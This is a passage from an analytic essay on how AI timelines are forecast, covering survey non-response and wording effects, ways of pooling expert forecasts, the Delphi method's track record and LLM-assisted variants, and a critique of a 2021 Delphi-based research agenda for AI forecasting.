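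In the same poll, 52 per cent believed that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66 per cent thought AGI already existed or would within five years, at least 18 per cent must have held both views. Either they expected the breakthrough very soon, or they did not connect the two questions. The poll was an online questionnaire with 103 respondents, so these figures deserve little weight, but the overlap shows why people's opinions of current methods are a poor guide to when they expect AGI.

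### Who does not answer

Response rates to the AI Impacts surveys have fallen from 17 per cent in 2022 to about 14 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in December 2024. In the latest round, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5 per cent, if none of the non-respondents would have answered the same way, to 95 per cent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey's large sample does not narrow the range.

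Non-response biases a survey most when people decline because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined because many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", as he told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others reacted as he did, the results overstate concern. Grace's team compared response rates across groups in 2023 and found that most were similar, which suggests little bias from traits like seniority or country. The comparison can't rule out bias from opinions, because nobody knows the opinions of people who did not reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the methods but concedes that the group's terse write-up of the 2022 survey may have contributed to some of the misunderstandings.

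Higher payments might raise the response rate. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 round, put the total paid to respondents at $138,000 and suggested inviting 4,000 people at random and offering a much higher fee, such as $100. The same budget would then pay for 1,380 replies, a response rate of about 35 per cent. That survey would probably be better, even with half as many respondents.

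AI Impacts thinks its latest survey round under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples from. Interviews are a poor way to fill this gap. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that campaigns about AI risk, recorded 22 conversations with current and former staff of such companies, but as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* points out, it found the participants through its own contacts, and many came from safety teams.

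### How the wording changes the answer

The best-known framing effect is the gap of decades between forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labour. A subtler one depends on which number respondents are asked for. In 2016, Grace's team asked half of the respondents for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The two formats seemed to give different results, even though both describe the same probability curve. *Forecasting Transformative AI* points out, however, that nobody had tested the difference statistically and that there was no way to tell which format was more accurate. Grace's team combined the results from both.

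Someone with no settled view might say "thirty years" when asked how long it will be before an event has a 50 per cent chance of having happened, then give a cautious 20 per cent when asked how likely it is within thirty years. These answers contradict each other, even though neither is careless.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists to predict how the panel would vote, when the time came, between scenarios for 2030, one of which was "rapid" progress. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 per cent, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, and expects a quarter of her colleagues to misjudge it as rapid, would answer 25 per cent. A blogger called titotal spotted the error, and the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, its forum post about the panel.

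Results also depend on whether the question mentions existential risk. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is compatible with half of AI Impacts' respondents giving it a chance of 10 per cent or more, because people can think a disaster fairly likely and still be more concerned about something else.

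### Pooling the answers

Once the answers are in, somebody has to turn hundreds of probability curves into one date. Suppose three experts give these probabilities that a certain kind of AI will exist by each year:

| Expert | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Ben | 25% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Carla | 0% | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Average | 25% | 40% | 50% | 60% |

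Ana reaches an even chance in 2040 and Ben in 2050. Carla reaches it only in 2300, far off the table. The median of those three dates is 2050. Grace's team instead averages the probabilities. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is expert *i*'s probability that the event happens by year *t*, the pooled curve for *n* experts is

*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*,

which here reaches 50 per cent in 2060. Averaging the three dates themselves gives 2130, which nobody believes. If Carla changed her date from 2300 to 3000 without altering her probabilities up to 2080, the first two results would stay where they are and the third would jump to 2363.

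No method is correct in general. The median of the dates would be 2050 whether Carla said 2060 or "never", so it ignores how sceptical she is. Averaging probabilities gives her doubts some weight, which makes sense if she might be right, but a minority of firm sceptics can then delay the group's date by decades. Grace (2022) called the headline figure a "complicated aggregate forecast" in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

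The 2018 survey shows the same effect in real answers. For a single system doing 99 per cent of tasks, the median date for a 50 per cent chance was 50 years away and the mean was 106. The means are also logically inconsistent. One system that can do 90 per cent of tasks would also meet the condition that AI systems can do 90 per cent between them, so it cannot come first, yet its mean date is earlier (61 years away against 65). A few very large answers are enough to cause this inconsistency. The researchers also discarded answers above 5,000 years, which they read as "never". Fifteen of the 164 respondents gave at least one such answer, and dropping these answers makes the pooled dates somewhat too early.

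Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee preferred a third approach, fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and taking the median curve, which gave 56 years for the same scenario. In theory, the median curve crosses 50 per cent at the median of the individual dates, so the extra six years probably come from the fitting. Their type of curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass exactly through three answers.

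The method of pooling forecasts also affects how much expert opinion appears to change. In 2023, 1,321 researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a median probability of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for extinction or similar disempowerment, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. A year later, the median was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. The estimated risk therefore doubled if measured by the median, but rose by about an eighth if measured by the mean.

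The choice matters this much only because researchers disagree so widely. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the median and mean of their answers were both about 10 per cent. He doubts that these are independent judgments, since nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or the like. Agreement among models is also no evidence that people agree. For human surveys, the best remedy is to publish individual answers so that others can pool them differently. Tom Adamczewski has made this easier for the 2023 survey by releasing open-source code with his reanalysis, which *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces.

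## The Delphi method and its use on the future of AI

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions, see a summary of the other panellists' answers, ideally with their reasons, and can then revise their own. In a survey, each expert's first answer is final. The Delphi method aims to pool the panel's knowledge without letting its most senior or most talkative member decide the result.

### How a Delphi study works

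Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, list four features that define a Delphi: anonymity, repeated questioning, controlled feedback, and a statistical average that serves as the group's answer. The person running the study, known as the facilitator, usually works through five steps:

1. The facilitator recruits a panel. Rowe and Wright recommend 5 to 20 experts from different specialities. In two experiments with groups of 3 to 11 people, size made no clear difference to accuracy.
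2. Panellists answer alone and anonymously. In the classical version they begin by saying which issues matter, and the facilitator turns their replies into a questionnaire. Most studies skip this stage and start with fixed questions.
3. The facilitator sends everyone a summary, usually the median and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. Panellists whose answers fall outside the quartiles may have to give reasons, which the others read without names attached.
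4. Panellists keep or revise their answers. Nobody else knows who has changed their mind, so nobody loses face.
5. The facilitator repeats the feedback and revision until the answers settle, then reports the final median or mean. Rowe and Wright think three rounds of fixed questions are generally enough.

The rounds stop when the panel's answers stop changing, even if panellists still disagree. If half the panel settles on 2035 and the other half on 2080, both with good reasons, further rounds would only pressure them to conform. Panellists also tend to drop out after each round. This does little harm if the busiest people leave, but if the sceptics lose interest first, the median moves even though nobody has changed their mind.

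The final forecast normally weights every panellist equally. Giving the best forecasters more weight would help if the facilitator knew who they were, but self-rated expertise has mostly been a poor guide. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, so equal weights are hard to improve on for AI timelines.

### An example with five panellists

Suppose a facilitator asks five panellists for the year by which a certain kind of AI has a 50 per cent chance of existing. After the first round, they all read that one panellist expects AI to speed up AI research and another expects robots to lag far behind software. They then answer again.

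| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | 2032 | 2038 |
| Panellist B | 2040 | 2045 |
| Panellist C | 2050 | 2050 |
| Panellist D | 2065 | 2055 |
| Panellist E | 2100 | 2080 |
| Median | 2050 | 2050 |
| Interquartile range | 2040–2065 (25 years) | 2045–2055 (10 years) |

With five answers, the quartiles are the second earliest and second latest dates. The range between them shrinks from 25 years to 10, while the median stays the same. If the AI actually arrives in 2042, the median is off by eight years in both rounds, but only the first range includes 2042. A minister who saw only the final result would therefore have more confidence in a forecast that had not improved.

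The interquartile range measures how much the panellists' central dates differ, so it is not a margin of error. All five could have answered 2050 even if each thought 2035 and 2090 were quite possible. To find out how uncertain the panellists are, a facilitator has to ask a separate question, for example by requesting the dates by which they think the event is 10 and 90 per cent likely.

Rowe and Wright report that opinions in Delphi panels generally converge over the rounds, which could happen because panellists learn from each other or because they drift towards the average. In a 1996 experiment, they tried to separate these two explanations. Some participants answered again with no feedback, others saw the group's means and medians, and others saw people's reasons but no averages. Accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons. They were less inclined to change their forecasts, but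 the changes they made tended to be towards the right answer. The other participants made larger changes that were not generally improvements.

Two other teams found that giving people feedback was no better, or even worse, than just asking them to think again. Most such experiments gave people averages without arguments. So when an AI study shows its panel only a median and then reports growing agreement, much of that agreement may be conformity.

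### Policy and real-time versions

The panel above is a forecasting Delphi, in which panelists predict what will happen or when, whereas a policy Delphi has them consider what should be done. *The art in policy Delphi practice*, a review of more than 100 policy Delphi exercises, traces the method to a wish to involve the groups a decision affects. The facilitator wants the best arguments on each side of an issue, so the exercise may succeed even if the panel ends up clearly divided. Later events can't prove a policy panel right or wrong, so its results provide little evidence about the accuracy of Delphi forecasts.

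A real-time Delphi has no rounds. Participants answer on a website, see the group's current results, and can revise their answers until the study closes. Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease proposed this version in 2006, mainly to save time. In some designs, people who join late see the group's median before answering. The study then has no initial set of independent answers, and the first few participants may have a lot of influence. A study can be both a real-time Delphi and a policy Delphi, since the first term describes its procedure and the second its purpose.

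Grace's team has surveyed AI researchers about HLMI in several years, but these surveys are not a Delphi because respondents don't see each other's answers and revise their own. A second round could help to explain the 69-year gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour. Rowe and Wright recommend showing forecasters any inconsistencies in their probabilities and letting them resolve these. A facilitator could ask every panellist both questions and point out any contradiction between the answers. If the gap then closed, the wording had probably caused it. If it persisted, the panellists' reasons would at least show how they understood the two questions.

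### How well Delphi has done in experiments

The main evidence on Delphi's accuracy comes from *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review by Gene Rowe and George Wright in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. They compared Delphi with "statistical groups", in which people answer separately and their answers are averaged. Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it beat other structured procedures, such as the nominal group technique, in which people discuss their estimates before making final judgments alone.

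The score of twelve to two overstates the evidence for Delphi. In their 2001 account, Rowe and Wright report that only five of the twelve studies found significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may have used the same data. Another five found Delphi better more often than not, or by a margin that could have been chance. The last two found an advantage only under certain conditions. A tally also counts small and large improvements equally. The results still favour Delphi over a simple average, but do not show that the gain is large.

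Delphi's sharpest critic was Harold Sackman, who worked at RAND, where the method was developed. In the mid-1970s he argued that Delphi researchers ignored the normal standards for designing questionnaires and choosing samples, and that the agreement they reported came partly from pressure to conform. He wanted people to stop using conventional Delphi until somebody had validated it. Olaf Helmer, one of the method's creators, replied that the attack rested on misconceptions, and *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to the responses in 1975.

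Sackman's overall verdict on Delphi looks too harsh, since most of the experiments Rowe and Wright reviewed favoured the method at least slightly. His complaint about research standards is better supported. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which J. Scott Armstrong wrote to accompany the 1999 review, notes that there were few validation studies and that these often omitted the relevant conditions. Rowe and Wright, though much more favourable to Delphi than Sackman was, also criticise researchers for paying too little attention to how they carry it out. On what they call a harsh interpretation, the experiments tested different techniques under one name and reveal little about Delphi itself.

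### Delphi and prediction markets

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's forecast. Kesten Green, Armstrong and Andreas Graefe compared prediction markets with Delphi in the journal *Foresight* in 2007, by argument rather than experiment. Markets run continuously and reward people for acting on what they believe, but they need many traders and a clear outcome, and traders don't have to explain their reasons. Delphi works with a handful of people and records their reasons, though panellists may give in to group pressure. Green, Armstrong and Graefe concluded that forecasters used Delphi far too little.

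Graefe and Armstrong followed this with a laboratory test, published in 2011. They had 227 people answer ten factual questions in face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi panels or prediction markets. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four methods. Delphi beat the meetings on two of the ten questions and matched them on the rest, while the markets did worse than the meetings on three. Delphi was also more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates.

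For AI timelines, the practical differences probably matter more than these small gaps in accuracy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a bet on a distant event ties up the bettor's money until the question is settled, and that a wealthy trader can manipulate a market with few participants. A Delphi panel can discuss 2070 without either problem, but its members have nothing at stake and may have retired by the time anyone can check their answers. Markets also respond faster to news than Delphi forecasts, which don't change after the last round closes.

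### How far the tests resemble AI timelines

Many of the Delphi experiments used students, and some asked "almanac" questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter, whose answers are already in reference books. Others had students forecast the winning margins in college football games. These questions are convenient because researchers can score them at once or within days. A forecast of when AGI will arrive may take decades to score, and its arrival would have no close precedent.

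The Delphi results most relevant to AI are mixed. Parenté and colleagues found in 1984 that Delphi rounds improved forecasts of *when* an event would happen but not of *whether* it would. AI timelines involve both judgments. If an expert thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AGI will ever arrive, the rounds might improve her estimate of when it would arrive but not the 70 per cent estimate. A study that collects only a year does not record how likely experts think AGI is to arrive at all.

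In Klaus Brockhoff's 1975 study, Delphi groups seemed to be more accurate than ordinary meetings on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts. Rowe and Wright caution that the forecasting questions may have been harder. Even that explanation would be a reason to doubt Delphi forecasts of AGI, which is also hard to predict.

Expertise seems to matter too. In 1971, Jolson and Rossow put almanac questions to staff from a computing company and to naval personnel. Each panel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from its own field and less accurate on the others. Rowe and Wright attribute the loss of accuracy to people who know nothing about a subject having no reason to hold on to their first guess, so they move towards an average of other uninformed guesses.

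AI researchers know a good deal about current systems but may know very little about when machines will outperform people at every task. Rowe and Wright review the wider research and report that expertise is more useful for judging the present than for predicting change. If nobody is an expert on the date of AGI, the Delphi rounds might pool ignorance, as they did with the out-of-field questions. However, different people are experts on different parts of the problem. A chip designer can estimate future hardware costs, and an economist can judge how quickly firms adopt new tools. A panel would make better use of Delphi by estimating these parts first and explaining its reasoning than by going straight to a date.

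Rowe and Wright also advise asking for frequencies instead of probabilities where possible, because people handle frequencies better. In one experiment, students were overconfident about individual quiz answers but accurately estimated how many they had got right in total. This advice is difficult to follow for AGI, which will arrive only once, if at all, and so has no frequency to estimate. A facilitator could ask how often engineers have delivered ambitious technologies within twenty years of promising them, but the panel would have to agree on which technologies to count.

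The closest thing to a test of the Delphi method on AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists exchanged arguments about threats to humanity. It differed from a classical Delphi because the participants debated in teams. Sarma and colleagues note that the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured deliberation. The tournament can't show which group was right, but it suggests that when a Delphi panel agrees quickly about advanced AI, the reason may be who was invited.

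### What Delphi studies have asked about AI

In a 2025 review in *Futures*, Ido Alon and colleagues examined 13 Delphi studies of AI's future carried out between 2014 and 2024. According to Sarma and colleagues, the 13 cover applications in health care and manufacturing as well as the general development of AI's capabilities. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) cite the review to support their claim that few if any Delphi studies had examined how to govern AI. They ran a two-round policy Delphi with European policymakers, researchers and campaigning organisations to identify the main tensions in the development of AI governance in Europe.

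Health studies tend to ask what AI will do inside a single service. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Services by 2030* surveyed 27 experts from several countries in three rounds between September 2024 and March 2025. At the end, they still had not reached consensus on seven items. Stopping there was reasonable if the answers had settled, and listing the seven items is more informative than reporting only the agreements. *Forecasting the future of smart hospitals*, by Jovy-Klein, Stead and colleagues, used a real-time Delphi to ask how AI and other digital technologies might change hospitals. Neither topic requires AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

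*Brace for Impact* (2024) covers society as a whole and combines a Delphi process with a probabilistic model of AI and geopolitics up to 2040. Its most striking result is a high probability of AI-induced unemployment reaching 40 to 50 per cent, reported in SBS Swiss Business School's summary of the work, *2023/2024 Study on Future Societal Scenario for 2025–2040* (2025). American unemployment peaked at around 25 per cent in the Great Depression, so a forecast this extreme needs a good explanation. Because the study mixes expert judgment with a model, the figure cannot be treated as the expert panel's view alone.

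The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, got a much lower number in an earlier real-time Delphi on work and technology. On average, its participants estimated that world unemployment would be about 24 per cent in 2050. The two figures differ in their dates and in what they measure, but they are too far apart to be treated as a single Delphi forecast of AI's effect on jobs.

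The Millennium Project has also done the Delphi work that deals most directly with AGI. It first asked several dozen AI specialists and other leading figures 22 questions about governing the transition to AGI. It then ran a real-time Delphi in which a wider group assessed possible rules for developers, governments and the United Nations. The study started from the prospect of AGI and examined how the world should manage it. Gruetzemacher's 2019–20 Delphi was even further from producing a timeline, since its panel was choosing priorities for forecasting research.

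Leaving aside the one on work and technology, none of the six AI studies described here by name or organiser set out to estimate when AGI or transformative AI would arrive. Sarma and colleagues, in their account of expert AGI forecasting, give dates from several surveys but none from a Delphi panel. Delphi, the best-known method in journals for pooling expert judgment, has therefore contributed very little to the debate about timelines.

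One explanation is that Delphi is unsuited to such questions. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) argues that the method usually yields qualitative insights and is useful for long-term questions about changing systems, but is a poor choice for anyone who needs precise numbers. This fits recent practice better than the method itself, since RAND's large forecasting study of 1964 asked Delphi panels for the dates of future advances, including advances in automation. Researchers could do the same for AGI today, and would learn something from the panellists' reasons even if the dates proved wrong.

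### Language models in a Delphi study

Delphi studies are slow, which is a particular problem for AI because a panel's answers may be out of date before publication. In *Futures* in December 2025, Yuri Calleo and Francesco Pilla proposed a "Real-Time AI Delphi", which adds generative AI models to a real-time Delphi to help the panel work towards consensus. Sarma and colleagues think this could shorten the process and reduce the number of experts who drop out. Few newcomers to a website will read a hundred earlier comments, but a language model can condense them into a page within seconds.

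The objection is that whoever writes the summary can steer the panel. Suppose nine panellists expect AGI before 2040 because compute is growing quickly, and three expect it after 2080 because robots still struggle in ordinary homes. A model might write that "most experts expect rapid progress, although some urge caution". This is accurate, but it omits the sceptics' argument, so panellists whom that argument might have convinced never see it. Rowe and Wright's experiment suggests that reasons are the most valuable part of the feedback, which makes the omission more worrying.

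Human facilitators have the same power. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, makes the facilitator responsible for passing on important information, since the experts never meet. But a popular model could introduce the same slant into many studies, not just one. Nello, a doctor who worked on an AI-assisted Delphi about RNA-based medicines in 2026, warns with his co-authors that language models often hallucinate and cannot reliably cite their sources. A further difficulty in studies of AI's future is that the company that built the model may profit if people believe powerful AI is close.

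Researchers could measure how much a model's summary steers a panel by dividing the panel at random, giving one half the summary and the other half the original comments, and comparing how far each half's median moves. Letting panellists open the full comment behind each summarised point would also help, and would take almost no effort.

*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* goes further and replaces the experts with text from language models to explore the future of generative AI. The paper acknowledges that models have biases, lack information from after their training data ends, and can give different results depending on how the exercise starts. A deeper problem is that the models may have little new information to exchange. Rowe and Wright discuss a 1990 experiment in which Delphi did no better than averaging, and point out that the panellists gained nothing from exchanging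 information because they all had the same information. Language models trained on much the same text are in a similar position. Kauk doubted that the models he questioned about AI risk gave independent answers, and a panel of models may likewise largely repeat the human forecasts it was supposed to supplement.

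## The 2021 research agenda for forecasting AI progress

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a Delphi panel which questions about AI forecasting most needed research, and which methods researchers should use to answer them. Most Delphi panels on AI make predictions or evaluate policies instead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues knew of no earlier research agenda for AI forecasting, although doctors, art therapists and school counsellors had used Delphi to set research priorities in their own fields.

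The preprint came out in 2020 and the journal article in September 2021. Their abstracts are nearly identical and report the same findings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the field lacks an "objective" overview. In the journal version, they changed that word to "balanced" and cut a sentence about the paper's layout. All the scores given here are from the preprint.

### How the panel worked

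The team invited 32 people with experience in economics, technology forecasting, AI forecasting or related work such as running scenario workshops. Fifteen took part, nine of them only after a reminder. Both invited government experts took part, as did five of the twelve academics, four of the eight people from industry and four of the ten from nonprofits.

In the first questionnaire, panellists answered four open questions: whether AI forecasting was, or could be, a well-defined research topic, what researchers should ask, which methods they should use and what they were neglecting. Panellists generally agreed that the topic was well defined or could become so. The authors classed roughly 60 per cent of the views on methods as favouring statistical ones, 25 per cent judgmental ones and 15 per cent hybrid ones.

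Four facilitators then merged duplicate answers, grouped related questions and put everything in a shared document, where panellists could comment anonymously. In the second round, twelve of the fifteen panellists rated a list of 38 questions and 29 methods, scoring each item from 1 to 5 for importance and again for feasibility. They could skip items.

The study ended there, without the feedback and revision of a classical Delphi. Participants could argue only during the comment period, which drew two minor comments. Those who gave a method 1 out of 5 did not learn why a colleague had given it 5. The scoring was therefore closer to an ordinary survey of twelve people, although they had helped write the questions. The authors call their process a customised Delphi, and they knew of a stricter precedent, a research agenda for school nursing in Florida whose panel had ranked its topics over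 two rounds.

### What the panel rated highly

The table gives the main scores. The standard error roughly measures how much an average might change if a different group of similar people had done the rating.

| Item | Type | Importance | Standard error of importance | Number rating importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How best to validate forecasts of AI progress | Question | 4.62 | 0.26 | 8 | 3.84 |
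| How to use forecasts to inform decision makers | Question | 4.54 | 0.26 | 8 | 3.34 |
| Which targets matter for near-term decisions | Question | 4.48 | 0.21 | 11 | 3.83 |
| How effective long-term forecasting can be | Question | 4.10 | 0.31 | 9 | 2.13 |
| What timelines imply | Question | 3.68 | 0.34 | 8 | 3.14 |
| Hybrid methods | Method | 4.52 | 0.34 | 6 | 3.78 |
| Extrapolation | Method | 4.07 | 0.27 | 6 | 4.40 |
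| Literature review | Method | 3.88 | 0.35 | 8 | 4.43 |
| Delphi | Method | 3.69 | 0.36 | 7 | 4.29 |
| Prediction markets | Method | 3.18 | 0.56 | 8 | 3.71 |
| Forecasting tournaments | Method | 2.99 | 0.42 | 8 | 3.93 |

For comparison, the average question scored 3.83 for importance and 3.35 for feasibility, and the average method 3.64 and 3.88.

The agenda's highest priority is validation, which means checking whether forecasts turn out to be right. Without it, nobody knows which methods or forecasters to trust, and few precise forecasts about AI had come due by 2020. The panel thought this work was important and fairly easy to do. It rated the question of how effective long-term forecasting can be as the least feasible of all 38 questions.

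The difference makes sense if panellists were thinking about how long forecasts take to check. Researchers can soon check old predictions, or new ones about next year, but they must wait thirty years to check a thirty-year forecast. They could get around this by finding out whether people who do well on short-range questions also do well on long-range ones. If so, a forecaster's record over two years would be some guide to her forecast for 2050, but otherwise researchers would learn little about timelines from short-range tests.

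The score of 2.13 is hard to interpret, however, because the questionnaire did not define "effective" or "long term". The authors decided only afterwards that "long term" meant more than five years. Some panellists may have rated how feasible it is to measure the accuracy of long-range forecasts, and others may have rated how feasible it is to make accurate ones.

The panel also wanted forecasts to be useful. After validation, its two most important questions were both about decision makers. Another high-scoring question, at 4.17, was about "information hazards", or harms from spreading true information. For example, a government that published a credible forecast that a rival was two years from a decisive AI weapon might start a race it had hoped to avoid.

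### Why the authors think timelines have limited value

Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that timelines for radically transformative AI matter, mainly because of the risk of catastrophe. But they think existing timelines are less valuable than they could be because they predict "abstract, poorly defined notions" such as HLMI. There is no measure of progress towards HLMI, so someone who predicted in 2016 that it would arrive in 2060 couldn't check in 2020 whether the forecast was on course, as someone forecasting progress in chess could. They would rather use surveys for short- and medium-range forecasts, or to find out which areas of life AI is likely to affect. They would welcome separate timelines for many scenarios, but suspect that these would be too difficult to produce.

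The agenda's alternative is to break large targets into parts. In one proposed experiment, a forecaster would predict the best score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, on 1 January 2021. She would base the prediction on the sizes of the largest trained model and the largest cleaned dataset. If it was wrong, she would soon know whether she had misjudged how fast models were growing or how much size improves scores, and could correct that part of her reasoning.

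This would produce better-tested forecasts, but of something much less important. A forecast of SuperGLUE scores is of little use to a minister planning for the 2040s. The agenda acknowledges that a forecasting target may be useless to decision-makers even if experts can clearly determine the outcome. It suggests showing policymakers old technology forecasts and asking which ones would have helped.

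The panel suggested a possible compromise by asking whether forecasters could identify a "minimum viable timeline", such as the date by which strong AI has a 10 per cent chance of existing. For someone preparing for the worst, that date is more useful than the median. The question averaged only 3.00 for importance and 2.50 for feasibility, but ratings of its importance varied more than for almost any other question, so some panellists must have thought it important.

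The agenda is right that a date for HLMI is not very informative on its own, but it undervalues repeating a vague question in the same words. The AI Impacts surveys have done this, and their date for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. None of these dates is very reliable, but the change is decent evidence that researchers now expect advanced AI sooner than they did.

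### How much twelve raters can show

Eight people rated the importance of validating forecasts, and their ratings had an average of 4.62 and a standard deviation of 0.74. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters, which is 0.74/√8, or about 0.26. Two standard errors below the average is about 4.1, and two above it is above the top of the scale.

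To compare two items, treat their ratings as independent and combine the standard errors:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

Validation scored 0.08 higher than informing decision makers, but the standard error of that difference is 0.37, so the gap is far too small to be meaningful. Even the two questions tied for tenth place, at 4.11, are only about one and a half standard errors behind first place, short of the usual threshold of two. The whole top ten could easily have come out in a different order. Many of the same people rated both items in each pair, so some of the gaps might be more reliable than this calculation suggests, but checking that would require each person's individual ratings.

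Some larger differences are more reliable. Validating forecasts and judging long-term forecasts differ in feasibility by about four standard errors. Validation's average importance rating is also about three standard errors above the 3.00 for creating a new discipline, similar to psychometrics, for measuring AI.

Hybrids and extrapolation both scored higher than forecasting tournaments by more than two standard errors. The scores are not enough to establish that hybrids are better than extrapolation, or that Delphi is better than tournaments or prediction markets. Even the gaps larger than two standard errors are probably exaggerated, because the highest and lowest of 29 averages tend to belong to items whose raters happened to be generous or harsh.

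The panel's ratings only modestly support the abstract's claim that statistical methods "seem more promising" than judgmental ones. Across all the methods in each class, the average importance rating was 3.77 for statistical methods and 3.46 for judgmental ones. Five of the nine top-rated methods are statistical and only one is judgmental, but the ninth method beat the tenth by just 0.04, and the top fifteen include seven statistical methods and five judgmental ones.

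The authors themselves doubted the low scores for judgment. They cite Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his work on superforecasters, who had long criticised expert opinion and scenario analysis but had come to support using both for AI. They argue that his change of mind deserves extra weight because it went against his published views. That is a reason to take Tetlock seriously, but one person's remarks in a conversation at an effective altruism conference do not show that the panel was wrong.

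### Gaps and mistakes in the ratings

Many ratings are missing, and no method got more than nine of the possible twelve ratings for importance. Only two people rated item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. The general headings "statistical forecasting techniques" and "judgmental forecasting techniques" also got two ratings each. It is not known why panellists skipped items. If people mostly rated methods they knew and liked, a specialist method could get a high average from the few people who favoured it.

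The preprint is inconsistent about how many respondents rated hybrid methods, which came first overall. The count is six for importance and five for feasibility in the results table, five in the discussion, and two in a footnote. The footnote is probably wrong, since hybrids are not among the three methods listed elsewhere in the preprint as having two ratings. Whichever count is right, at most half of the raters assessed hybrid methods.

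A transcription error removed the question "What are the most important forecasting targets?" from the second round. It was the lead question of the group that had drawn the most interest in the first round. Because of the error it received no score, though its sub-questions all scored above average for importance.

The wording of the items also seems to have affected the results. The proposal for a discipline like psychometrics tied for last in importance among the questions, while "aggregating into metrics for human comparison" came third among the methods. The authors think the two items address much the same problem. If they are right, the difference in wording changed the score by more than a point on a five-point scale, far more than the gap between most neighbouring items.

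Despite these problems, the agenda is still reasonably useful as a list of things to work on, because someone thought each item worth proposing, but it is much less reliable as a ranking. The authors present it as exploratory and warn readers not to treat a low score as proof that a question is unimportant.

### Who was on the panel

The study kept its panellists anonymous, but when Gruetzemacher and colleagues announced the preprint on LessWrong in August 2020, they described the fifteen as leading researchers, "the majority of whom are members of this community". A majority of fifteen is at least eight, and three panellists did not return ratings, so at least five of the twelve raters were members, and possibly all of them. The post doesn't define membership, which could mean anything from commenting on the forum to working for an organisation connected with it.

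The authors also had ties to the community. They thank the AI Safety Research Program, which brought together 20 students and junior researchers from October 2019 to March 2020 to work in teams on long-term AI safety, according to its *AISRP 2019*. The study may have been one of the programme's projects, since the authors looked up their panellists' citation counts in February 2020, while it was running, but they don't say so.

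David Manheim, one of the five authors, had received $30,000 for work on existential risk from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective-altruist fund, according to its *August 2019* (2019). In *December 2021*, the fund's managers, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, report a further $70,000 for him, mainly for work on biological risks and policy. Neither grant was for the agenda. Gruetzemacher is an assistant professor of business analytics and a research affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the centre's staff page, *Ross Gruetzemacher*.

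Only ten of the 27 invited experts who had published on AI forecasting took part. All five invited experts who had not published on it also took part, and all five had helped to develop forecasting platforms such as prediction markets. The authors acknowledge that practitioners seem to be overrepresented, but think the panel broadly resembles the people they invited. That may be true, but the invited group was itself small and well connected.

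Judged by its venue and method, the agenda still counts as work from outside the effective-altruist research community, but it is much weaker as an independent check on that community's priorities. The panel gave above-average importance to using forecasts to reduce risks and to finding plausible paths to transformative AI. Open Philanthropy had the same priorities, so the panel's view should not count as separate confirmation.

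The panel's answers are more persuasive where they went against its members' likely inclinations. LessWrong's users have written a great deal about timelines, yet the panel rated the implications of timelines slightly below average. Prediction markets and tournaments both scored badly, even though five of the fifteen members were builders of forecasting platforms and might have been expected to rate both highly.

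The score for prediction markets should be read cautiously, because panellists disagreed about them more than about any other method that more than two people rated. Some may have been very keen and others dismissive. Publishing separate averages for forum members and other panellists would have helped show how much membership affected the scores, but with so few raters it might also have identified individuals.

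### What has happened to its proposals

The panel's ratings did not translate directly into research projects, so the authors devised most of the concrete proposals themselves. A reader commented on the LessWrong post that making progress on the questions would probably be harder than listing them. One of the authors agreed and replied that the team was working on a few parts of the agenda in another project. A copy of the post shows three links to it, all from the Effective Altruism Forum, including one from a directory of open research questions. These links show some interest within the community, but not how often academics have used the agenda.

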